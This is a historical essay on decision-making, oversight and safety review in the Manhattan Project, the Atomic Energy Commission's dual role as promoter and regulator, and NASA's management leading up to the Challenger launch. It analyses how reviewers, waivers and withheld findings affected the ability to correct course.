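Los Alamos first planned to use a gun design for both uranium and plutonium bombs. The gun would fire one piece of the material into another, and together they would be large enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. A stray neutron could start the reaction before the pieces had fully joined, and the material would then blow itself apart and release little of its energy.

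Some atoms split without being hit and can supply that stray neutron. The first measurements, on tiny samples of plutonium from a particle accelerator, suggested this happened rarely enough for a gun to work. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured plutonium from a reactor and found a much higher rate. Longer exposure to neutrons had turned some of it into another isotope, plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often, so no practical gun could bring the pieces together fast enough.

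By then the Hanford reactors were nearly ready to produce plutonium, but the plutonium gun could not use it. Oppenheimer, Groves and Conant agreed in July to abandon the gun. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides until it is dense enough to explode. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at the laboratory, had been working on it with a small group since 1943. In August Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion, with one new division for weapon physics and another for explosives. Hawkins and colleagues date Los Alamos's move from research to development to about that month. The implosion design worked when it was tested in July 1945.

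A single director with a clear goal could redirect hundreds of people within weeks, which is the best evidence in this history for giving one person the authority to correct course. But Oppenheimer also needed an alternative, which he had because a minority had kept working on an unpromising idea, and he needed Segrè's measurement. The sample Segrè measured came from a pilot pile that DuPont had built at Oak Ridge, although Groves's draft report to Roosevelt in December 1942 had recommended going straight to full-scale piles. Hanford did not deliver plutonium until early 1945, so without the pilot pile Los Alamos would probably have discovered the error most of a year later.

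### What Oak Ridge did not know

Enriched uranium can start a chain reaction by accident if too much collects in one place. The Army knew roughly how much metal a bomb required and reasoned that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much purified material. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them much more likely to split uranium. When uranium is dissolved in water, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb can produce a lethal burst of radiation.

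According to Feynman, the mistake came to light because Oak Ridge staff kept getting the uranium measurements wrong and Segrè wanted to visit to find out why. The Army objected because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information on site. Segrè eventually went, and saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. When he learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way, he asked whether it would explode, which nobody there had considered.

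Oppenheimer had Segrè survey the Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities. Segrè noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room. Feynman then went to the plant and found more boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons could pass between them. The solutions were simply to add cadmium to the liquids to absorb neutrons and to space the boxes further apart.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff rules without explaining the physics. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman replied that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel gave way and let Feynman explain the dangers, according to Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*.

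Feynman told the story decades later to entertain, with himself as the hero, so he may have embellished the dialogue. Still, it shows how compartmentalisation can prevent review. The people who could recognise the hazard were in New Mexico, far from the containers in Tennessee. Oppenheimer had no formal power over Oak Ridge, but his threat to disclaim responsibility worked like a veto.

Accidents also happened at Los Alamos, even though everyone involved understood the danger. The physicist Harry Daghlian died after an experiment with a plutonium core in August 1945, and Louis Slotin died after another experiment with the same core in May 1946. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand.

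### The spies

Security officers failed to detect several Soviet spies at Los Alamos during the war. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British scientific mission and worked on implosion. Groves had accepted British assurances that the mission's members were trustworthy. In the approval model, this is equivalent to a second reviewer copying the first reviewer's decision. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed information to the Soviet Union.

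American codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet cables only in 1949. That August the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the implosion bomb.

The free discussion that helped Los Alamos find its mistakes also gave Fuchs a broad view of the work. Stricter compartmentalisation might have limited what he could betray, but it would have slowed research and perhaps left errors undetected. It would not have stopped all leaks, since Greenglass had a narrow job and still passed on sketches of what he was making.

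Some of the security effort was misdirected. Censors removed a shopping list from a letter by Feynman's wife because they thought it was a code. Meanwhile, workmen who found the gate inconvenient had cut a hole in the perimeter fence. Feynman repeatedly left through the gate and came back in through the hole before the guard wondered why he never saw him return.

### Congress, the public and the dissenters

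Congress funded the project, but very few of its members knew what the money was for. The first $85 million came from construction funds under the Army's Chief of Engineers. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee asked Roosevelt to seek at least $315 million more from Congress, and officials concealed the money in larger military appropriations. Stimson, Bush and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, briefed a few House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June. Harry Truman, who led a Senate investigation of war spending, asked about the project in 1943, but Stimson persuaded him not to investigate it. Truman received a full account only after becoming President in April 1945.

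The public had no say in the physical risks. The Military Policy Committee reported that one possible accident, though very unlikely, "would involve the complete destruction of life within a large area". It doubted that Tennessee was a safe place for the large piles, and Groves chose the more isolated Hanford site instead. The committee also wanted the government to cover all the contractors' losses and legal claims. The choice of site shows that people inside the project took public safety seriously. But nobody outside could check their judgement, and the people living near Hanford did not know what was being built there.

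The small group at the top also considered how to use the weapon. Arjun Makhijani notes that on 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb, at a meeting that also covered radioactive poisons and a cover story for Los Alamos. In May 1945 Stimson created the Interim Committee to advise Truman on the bomb and on its control after the war. Its members were civilians, and two of them, Bush and Conant, had helped oversee the bomb's development. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

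Several scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected. A group of seven under the physicist James Franck finished a report on 11 June that proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They warned that a surprise attack would damage trust in the United States and lead to an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but did not see Stimson, so it stayed with Stimson's staff. The Interim Committee's scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) considered a demonstration and replied on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

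Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had urged Roosevelt to begin the research in 1939, petitioned Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed the 17 July 1945 version of the petition. Szilard sent it through official channels. Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

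The petition might not have changed the President's mind, since his advisers had already considered a demonstration and rejected it. But the episode shows a serious failure of accountability, because the dissenters could reach him only through the general whose project they were questioning, and the general could delay their message until it was too late to have any effect.

Ordinary citizens learned of the project after the bombs fell. In the preface to the official report of August 1945, Smyth wrote that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and can carry out that responsibility wisely only if they are informed. The following year, Congress debated control of the technology and transferred it to a civilian commission. Even later histories depended on official permission. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson used classified files for *The New World* (1962), the standard account,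 but Atomic Energy Commission officials could alter their text, according to *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* from The President and the Bomb.

### How much of the speed was Groves's doing

Groves sped up the project. Within days of taking over, he bought a large stock of uranium ore and approved the purchase of the Tennessee site, which his predecessor had put off all summer. He also secured the highest priority rating for materials. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, initially refused but gave in at once when Groves threatened to tell the President that the board was unwilling to cooperate. By Groves's own account, the project then had few serious priority problems for nearly a year.

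The same story shows how much Groves depended on the President's support, without which his threat would have meant nothing. In its December 1942 report, held by the National Security Archive, the Military Policy Committee saw a good chance of producing bombs by the end of June 1945 if the project received the highest priorities. Without them, the committee could not predict a date, and it warned that delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort. The project got its priorities, and the test came about two weeks after the June date.

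Funding also mattered. The December report estimated that the whole programme would cost around $400 million, about a fifth of the eventual total, and the government kept paying as costs rose. Britain offers a rough comparison. Its scientists had worked on the bomb as long as the Americans and had a government minister, Sir John Anderson, in charge. Yet Britain did not plan to build full-scale plants during the war, partly because it lacked the workers and materials and partly because it was relying on the Americans to build them.

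Groves also needed companies that could build factories for processes nobody had run at scale. At Hanford, DuPont had a reactor working about 20 months after the site was selected, which few other organisations could have managed. The Lewis committee had recommended giving the operating firms "full responsibility and corresponding authority" for their part of the work. Much of the project's speed therefore came from contractors with considerable authority of their own, not from Groves alone.

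Much of the groundwork also came before him. By September 1942 the scientists had identified the main production methods and Roosevelt had approved a large programme. The Department of Energy concludes that no single decision created the project, and that the December 1942 approval followed almost inevitably from earlier decisions.

Some insiders thought the management had slowed them down. In a wartime memorandum, Szilard complained that administrators' attitude to the scientists had crippled the work from the start and had not changed through successive reorganisations. He was not a neutral judge, since he had a long-running feud with Groves, who distrusted him and had him followed. But the Oak Ridge episode suggests he had a point about the harm done by keeping knowledgeable people away from decisions.

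We cannot tell from one programme how much each factor contributed. The evidence suggests that Groves's authority let him turn exceptional priority and money into quick decisions. It gives little reason to think that a director with the same powers would have been nearly as fast without the priority, the money or the contractors.

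## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator, 1946–1975

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control Groves's laboratories, factories and bombs. War Department lawyers drafted a bill that gave formal authority to part-time commissioners and day-to-day management to an administrator, who could be a serving officer. Szilard and many other scientists campaigned against it, partly because they expected the administrator to dominate the commissioners. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five full-time civilian commissioners took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

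The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The AEC owned the fissile material, and no company could build and own a nuclear power plant. Information about how to design or make nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone worked it out, even if that person was a private citizen who had never seen a government file, and it stayed secret until the AEC declassified it.

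The Act also created an unusually strong oversight committee in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine members from each house, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Most joint committees could only study a subject and report on it, but this one could draft legislation and send it to both houses. Secrecy added to its influence, because other members of Congress rarely knew enough to argue with it. Congress now had much more oversight than in 1944, when Stimson briefed a few leaders, but the committee's 18 members exercised nearly all of it.

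### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the AEC had to consider whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium makes the explosion bigger, limited only by the difficulty of delivering the weapon.

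The AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine scientists and engineers created by the 1946 Act. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Conant and Fermi were members. Eight of the nine met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They reported a better than even chance that a concerted effort would produce the Super within five years, but none of the eight endorsed the effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wrote that the United States should never build the Super, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi also thought it wrong to start, but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. Both groups argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a Super anyway. The same report urged the AEC to study expanding production of fissile material and to step up work on battlefield atomic weapons,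 so the advisers were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent the report to President Truman in November with the commissioners' own recommendations. The AEC normally decided itself which weapons to develop, after consulting the Defense Department, but Lilienthal (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, explained that the commissioners thought this decision belonged to the President. Three commissioners, including Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the Manhattan Project, advised against the Super. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, go ahead with the weapon if the military agreed. The scientists' objections reached the President in about two weeks, whereas Groves had held Szilard's petition until it was too late to have any effect.

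Others were pressing Truman to build the bomb. The same memorandum warned him that members of the Joint Committee had come back from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic about an immediate programme, and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". McMahon, who now chaired the committee, was planning a special meeting on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could not let the Soviet Union be the only country with the weapon.

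Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council. Its members were Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Of the three, only Lilienthal had opposed the Super. The committee met Truman on 31 January 1950, and by participants' accounts the meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When his advisers said yes, he decided to go ahead.

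The advisers were wrong to doubt that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed nine months later. But the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct on the wider question of whether American security required the weapon. His conclusion depends on how the Soviet Union would have behaved if the United States had held back, which nobody can test.

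This review process worked fairly well, since the President received the objections in full from people who understood the weapon. The two sides mostly agreed about whether the bomb could be built, but disagreed about whether it would be a worse mistake to build it or not to build it.

The public had much less say. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, and the commissioners had expected public discussion to be useful. But Truman announced the decision after he had made it. He also wrote to Lilienthal, ordering that officials release nothing further about the weapon without his approval (Nonproarchive, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023).

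In 1954 the AEC, chaired by Strauss, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The original charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the commissioners based their final decision on his character and associations. After that, anyone who advised the AEC had a reason to be careful about opposing a project its chairman wanted.

### One agency with two jobs

By 1954 officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to develop civilian nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act that year let private companies own reactors. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), it also gave the AEC three tasks: to keep building weapons, to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. For experimental reactors, the Act required the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation needed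 to meet its obligations on security and public safety.

The AEC offered companies free research in its laboratories and waived its charges for the use of its nuclear fuel for seven years. Companies would pay to build and run the plants. Officials feared that strict rules would deter investors, and one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry before it got started. But officials also knew that a serious accident could destroy it.

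The Joint Committee was a strong overseer, but it pushed the AEC to hurry instead of acting as a counterweight. Its Democratic majority thought the AEC was too slow. In 1956 two committee members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and Congress only narrowly defeated the bill.

A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed each application, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. Both made recommendations to the commissioners, who made the decision, but neither could block a permit.

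### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so produces more fuel than it consumes. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors.

The safety advisers told the AEC in an internal report that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could operate at that site without endangering the public. They doubted the company could answer their questions on its proposed schedule, and urged the AEC to run more breeder experiments first.

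The public learned of this by accident. In June, Strauss was defending the AEC's budget before a House committee whose chairman doubted that the utilities would ever build the reactor. Strauss replied that they would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to give them a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the safety advisers' conclusions while trying to show why the agency needed research money. He then briefed Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman.

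The committee demanded the report. The AEC offered a copy only if the committee would keep it confidential, and the committee refused. When Michigan's governor asked for a copy, the AEC turned him down because the report was an internal document.

The regulatory staff were more optimistic than the outside advisers, since the company had agreed to run tests on the points in dispute. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional" to it. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety. He thought that the outstanding questions would very probably be resolved and that waiting for the answers might delay an important programme.

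Anderson had his staff study whether to assign promotion and regulation to separate agencies. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to recruit enough qualified people for an agency that only regulated. Anderson settled for smaller reforms that would give the safety committee a statutory basis, make its reports on licensing cases public and require a public hearing on every reactor application.

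The AEC disliked all three reforms, but Anderson attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted. Private insurers would insure a reactor for at most $60 million, and General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover per reactor, and the AEC accepted the reforms to get that cover.

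Three trade unions challenged the Fermi 1 permit. The AEC held hearings and confirmed the permit in 1959, but a court of appeals overturned that decision in 1960. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), a Supreme Court majority ruled that the AEC could allow construction on a provisional finding about safety and wait to make a definitive one until the company applied to operate the reactor. Justice Brennan wrote that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve some of the problems during construction. He added that the AEC would have no right to consider the company's investment when it made the later decision.

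Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, did not believe officials could ignore a company's investment. Once the company had spent millions, he argued, momentum would favour the applicant over the public, and no agency would want to be responsible for a "white elephant". The Court's decision came nearly five years after the original permit.

The majority's legal argument was reasonable. An unfuelled reactor cannot release radiation, so a mistaken construction permit mainly wastes money, provided that someone is later willing to refuse the operating licence. Douglas doubted that anyone would be. When a programme treats early approvals as provisional, the authority to correct them later has little value unless the people who hold it are willing to use it.

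The majority also noted that the AEC had repeatedly described its two-step licensing to the Joint Committee, which had never proposed changing it. The Court treated this inaction as approval by Congress, which shows that an overseer's silence can strengthen the agency it oversees.

Fermi 1 began operating in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a metal plate came loose inside the reactor and blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the fuel. Two fuel assemblies partly melted before the operators shut the reactor down, but no significant radioactivity was released. The plate was a late safety addition, part of a structure meant to protect the reactor vessel if fuel melted. The accident is therefore an example of Sagan's warning that an extra safeguard can cause the failure it is meant to contain. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed in 1972.

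The accident only partly supports the safety advisers' position in 1956, though critics have treated it as proof that they were right. The advisers had said that nobody knew enough to rule out danger at that site, and a partial meltdown ten years later fits that view. But they had not predicted that a plate would come loose, and more experiments before construction might not have revealed the problem. The AEC's decision to hide their report is harder to defend, because Michigan's governor had an obvious interest in knowing what the government's own experts thought.

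### The cooling tests

Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, including 31 in 1967 alone. The industry had experience only with reactors of up to about 200 megawatts, yet between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued construction permits for 38 reactors of more than 515 megawatts, before any of these designs had run.

The AEC had long assumed that if a reactor lost its cooling water and the core melted, the building around it would still contain the radioactivity. In 1966, at the urging of the safety advisers, it set up a task force to examine this assumption. The task force concluded the following year that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through the building, so the building could not be counted as an independent barrier. Public safety now depended mainly on the emergency cooling system, which would flood the core with water after a leak.

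Nobody had tested such a system at near full scale. The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to do so, but the project was badly managed and chronically late. The agency also diverted money from it to the fast breeder reactor, the AEC's favourite long-term project, over the objections of the safety advisers and regulatory staff.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water, but steam pressure kept it out of the core and about 90% of it flowed out through the original leak. The core of a power reactor was 12 feet long and the layout was quite different, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the result was unexpected and cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to judge cooling systems. An error in those calculations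 could affect many plants at once.

The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was then persuading President Nixon to support the breeder, and a safety scare might have lost the project votes in Congress. Utilities were also complaining about slow licensing. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests had spread by then, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, attacked the rules as vague. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts.

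The AEC agreed to hold public hearings, hoping to settle the matter for all plants at once. The hearings took up 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule, issued in December 1973, made small but important changes to the interim one. The hearings also made public disagreements among the AEC's own experts that the agency, with its interest in promoting nuclear power, had kept quiet.

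### Splitting the agency

The best argument for the combined agency was that it kept scarce expertise in one place. This was persuasive in 1957, when few people outside the government and its contractors understood reactors. The AEC's research programme found the cooling problem, and its own advisers had already warned that molten fuel could breach the containment building. Walker and Wellock also credit the regulatory staff with making cautious assumptions and imposing safety requirements that the industry opposed.

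These successes were mostly in detecting problems. When a safety finding threatened a project the AEC wanted, its leaders tended to withhold the finding or go ahead, expecting the problem to be solved. They did so with Fermi 1 and the cooling tests. Putting experts in the same organisation as the promoters helped the experts find faults, but it also let the promoters decide how to respond to them.

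Outsiders caught some mistakes that the agency had missed or resisted correcting. In 1970 the AEC announced plans to bury radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without having surveyed the geology thoroughly. The state geologist challenged the site, and the AEC had to drop it two years later. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency had made a "mockery" of a new law requiring it to consider the environmental effects of reactors. The AEC's next chairman, James Schlesinger, accepted the ruling. That October he told the industry that the agency would act as a referee, since nuclear power no longer needed the government to fight its battles.

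Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over civilian regulation in January 1975, attributes its creation to widespread criticism of the conflict between the AEC's duties as promoter and regulator. Another reason was that Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo, had asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

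The new commission inherited the AEC's licensing work, but its commissioners, unlike the AEC's, did not also have to promote reactors. A second new body, the Energy Research and Development Administration, took over research and weapons. The weapons plants remained outside the licensing system, so the government kept judging their safety itself. Naval Reactors, the submarine propulsion office housed partly in the AEC, also kept its separate arrangements.

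An independent regulator could still miss warning signs. In March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. The regulator responded by opening an office to review operating data and stationing at least two inspectors at every plant.

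It is hard to show that the split slowed licensing, because permits were already taking longer under the combined agency. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. The agency's licensing and inspection caseload had grown about sevenfold while its regulatory staff had grown by half, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The reactors were also larger and raised harder questions. Attempts to streamline the process had failed to shorten it.

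Licensing stopped for a time after Three Mile Island, and the first new full-power licence came in August 1980. The regulator then issued more than 40 in nine years. Utilities ordered no new plants after 1978, but by then many had also begun cancelling old orders, and a slow regulator alone would not explain those cancellations. An agency with no reactor programme to promote may well take longer over doubtful cases. But the AEC's history suggests that haste could also cause delay, since its attempt to settle the cooling question quietly in 1971 led to a year and a half of hearings.

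## Technical authority at NASA and in Naval Reactors

When Congress separated nuclear promotion from regulation in 1974, it left one programme, Naval Reactors, intact. Naval Reactors still designs the reactors for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers and enforces their safety rules. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) also let its space shuttle managers control the safety rules for their own work, and it lost two shuttles with their crews.

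Both programmes concentrated technical authority, which means ownership of the technical requirements and the right to waive them. A waiver lets a machine operate even though it fails a requirement, so whoever grants waivers can approve a step that the rules would block and leave the rules unchanged.

### Apollo under George Mueller

In the early 1960s Wernher von Braun's team designed rockets at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, while a NASA centre in Texas managed the spacecraft and another in Florida managed launches. George Mueller arrived from industry in September 1963 to run human spaceflight from headquarters. The Apollo Moon programme was then late and considerably over budget, according to Missouri S&T's *George Mueller*. Mueller quickly pushed for a reorganisation that put all three centres under his supervision, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported.

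According to *Building Saturn*, von Braun's engineers tested every component, ran long series of ground tests, and launched each stage by itself before flying the whole rocket. Mueller replaced this approach with "all-up" testing in a memorandum of 31 October 1963, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963). The Saturn V Moon rocket would fly complete, with the spacecraft on top, from its first launch, and would carry astronauts after only two or three flights.

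The idea shocked von Braun's team, who tried to convince Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, that it was foolish. Mueller recalled in Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that Seamans heard them out and then told them to talk to Mueller, whose decision they were disputing. Ernst Stuhlinger, one of von Braun's colleagues, said that Mueller won them over with a psychological rather than a technical argument.

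The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. The introduction published with Mueller's memorandum estimates that all-up testing saved at least several months, and a NASA history quoted by The Independent concludes that a landing in 1969 would have been impossible without it. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline, so NASA may well have missed the deadline without the time saved.

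In terms of the approval model, Mueller removed several reviews that even a good rocket would have had to pass one after another. The test flights carried no crew, which limited the harm a mistake could do, but Mueller admitted that a failure would have sent the whole programme and his reputation "down the drain".

He had authority over the centres, but there was no independent check on safety. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire in an Apollo capsule during a ground test. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket underneath held no fuel. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that headquarters briefly had a reliability office. The human spaceflight programme paid for it, and it had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. That left a "loose federation" in which contractors and project offices assessed the risks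 of their own work.

After the fire, Congress created an outside advisory panel and required NASA to set up separate safety offices at headquarters and the centres. The programmes that these offices oversaw still controlled much of the offices' funding.

### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made them in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one behind it. Since December 1982, however, NASA had officially treated the seal as having no backup, and a failure could destroy the shuttle.

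On paper, a shuttle launch needed approval at each of four levels in turn. Contractors certified their own hardware at Level IV, project managers at the centres reviewed it at Level III, the shuttle programme manager in Texas reviewed it at Level II, and a headquarters official chaired the final review at Level I.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced what information passed up this chain. In July 1985 NASA had imposed a launch constraint after finding erosion on a secondary O-ring. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. Arnold Aldrich at Level II and Jesse Moore at Level I knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The anomaly reports did not alert them either, because the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

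On 27 January 1986 crosswinds forced NASA to postpone Challenger's launch to the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past primary rings and left black soot in the grease. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon and became alarmed.

At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time they raised the problem with Marshall by telephone. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought they were recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, believed they were only raising questions and did not tell Aldrich.

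A longer teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, of Thiokol's seal task force, explained that cold would harden the rings and make them slower to close the gap. He compared the effect to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), which weakened the case that cold was to blame. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him.

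At that point Thiokol could in effect veto the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy challenged the engineers' reasoning. He later told the commission that Thiokol was effectively proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules, and that NASA might have had to wait until April to satisfy it.

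Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

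At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended a launch. Thiokol's managers now considered the temperature data inconclusive and argued that the secondary ring would seal if the primary one did not. NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup in 1982. Reinartz asked for other views and nobody dissented. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster director, was in Florida for the launch. After the call he told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

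Shortly before midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might delay recovery of the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings.

| Position | Official | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol, Level IV | Lund and Kilminster | The engineers' objection and the reasons for it |
| Marshall project offices, Level III | Mulloy and Reinartz | Thiokol's original recommendation and its reversal |
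| Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | William Lucas | Some people at Thiokol had objected, but the matter was settled |
| Shuttle programme manager, Level II | Aldrich | Nothing about the objection |
| Headquarters, Level I | Moore | Nothing about the objection |
| Launch director | Gene Thomas | Nothing about the objection |

In the morning an ice crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the surface of the right booster but did not report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that flying was safe with so much ice on the launch pad. Aldrich heard this warning but did not take it as a recommendation against launching. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous and found that ice did not cause the accident. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster,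 and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven crew members died.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. That night he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and he could not. Reversing the burden of proof did as much damage as removing a reviewer would have. If a reviewer must prove that a step is dangerous, every inconclusive test counts as an approval, and many tests of a new technology are inconclusive.

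The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's comments had much effect on him, and Mulloy pointed out that Thiokol itself had requested the break. Even if both men were right, Thiokol was reviewing its own product for a customer that had just made its displeasure clear.

### Missing information or a habit of accepting damage

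In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist Larry Heimann looked to NASA's changing organisational structure to explain the accident. He extended Landau's work on redundancy and analysed that structure in terms of series and parallel approval. A false approval means launching an unsafe shuttle, and a false rejection means holding back a safe one.

Challenger shows that the analysis has to count only reviewers who make their own checks, because an organisation chart can list others who do not. If four independent reviewers each let through 20% of bad launches, only 0.16% would get past all four. If the top three know only what the lowest one tells them, close to 20% get through. The commission found that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems and solve them internally, which left the two higher levels with little to review. Even after the accident,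 Mulloy maintained that the O-ring dispute was a Level III matter and that Level III had resolved it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises it, NASA's culture valued businesslike efficiency, production, hierarchy and rule-following, and over time people came to see anomalies as normal. Each shuttle that returned safely with damaged O-rings made the damage easier to accept. Vaughan (1997) stressed conditions that existed well before the launch decision and early warnings that NASA ignored or misread. The Rogers Commission described a similar progression: managers did not recognise the joint as a problem, then did not fix it, and eventually accepted the risk of flying with it.

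The two explanations differ on whether Aldrich and Moore would have stopped the launch if someone had told them. If missing information was the main problem, they probably would have. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation, and Lucas said that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. But both men were speaking after seven people had died. Headquarters and Marshall had also reviewed the joints in the summer of 1985, bypassing Aldrich's office. That supports Vaughan's explanation, because some people at headquarters had the information and still did not stop the flights.

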